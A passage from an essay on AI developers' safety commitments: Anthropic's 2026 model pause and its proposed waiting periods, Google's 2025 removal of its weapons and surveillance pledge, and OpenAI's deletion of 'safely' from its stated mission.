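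It is less clear whether the pause was a conflict case. Amodei describes the delays as costly, and a postponed product presumably loses sales. But Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have caused the rise, and Amodei could not have known how investors would react. Still, the company had other reasons to look careful. It had listed its shares 11 days earlier, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters that day, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei was also asking Congress to impose similar limits on everyone.

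As part of that request, Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. This difference follows the division in version 3.0 between what the company does and what it recommends for the industry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that the company would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Nobody outside the company can tell when that condition applies. Anthropic also judged its own compliance under the old policy, but outsiders could at least point to a threshold and ask where the safeguards were. The pauses show that Anthropic's present leaders will delay a model for safety. They are much weaker evidence of what later leaders would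 do under more pressure, which is the situation a rule is meant for.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. In its new principles, it promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

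In a blog post explaining the new principles, two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology in daily use, that countries were competing to lead it, and that democracies should win and work with companies to support national security. These developments are real, but they don't explain the deletion very well. Google had said in 2018 that it would keep working with the military in areas like cybersecurity and training, so it could already support national security without building weapons.

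Google also probably would not have accepted this reason in advance, because it made the pledge during an argument about military work and knew the demand existed. The change gives Google access to more defence contracts. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded it one worth up to $200 million and made similar awards to three other AI developers, though nothing public shows that the contract prompted the change. Management explained the change publicly but mentioned no independent approval. It discussed the new principles without stating that the old exclusions were gone, so readers had to compare the two texts to find out.

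This was a change of purpose. It also replaced a rule against building weapons with a standard that leaves the decision to whoever reviews the contract. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms a year later shows how much can depend on a specific written limit.

### "Safely" in OpenAI's mission

In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit said that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, it dropped "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and said that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

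Critics noticed the first deletion most, and it looks bad because the company was then restructuring to attract investors. OpenAI maintains that its mission has not changed. When it announced its plans for a public benefit corporation in May 2025, it said the new company would have the same mission. This position has some support, because the shorter sentence closely follows the 2018 Charter, which never had "safely" in its mission statement and deals with safety in a separate principle. OpenAI may simply have updated the filing to match wording it already used elsewhere.

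If that explanation is right, the change was only a rewording. It accounts for the deletion of "safely" fairly well, but it is less convincing for the phrase about financial return, which described a real constraint that investors wanted OpenAI to loosen. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing a sentence or two explaining each deletion. A tax form has no space for explanations, and readers discovered the changes by comparing old filings.

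OpenAI's deletion of the word "safely" probably matters less in practice than its agreement with California on how its directors decide safety issues. A reviewer should check whether that agreement changed any decisions before drawing conclusions from the deletion. The reviewer should be equally cautious if OpenAI restores the word, because doing so would be easy and would not oblige anyone to delay a model.
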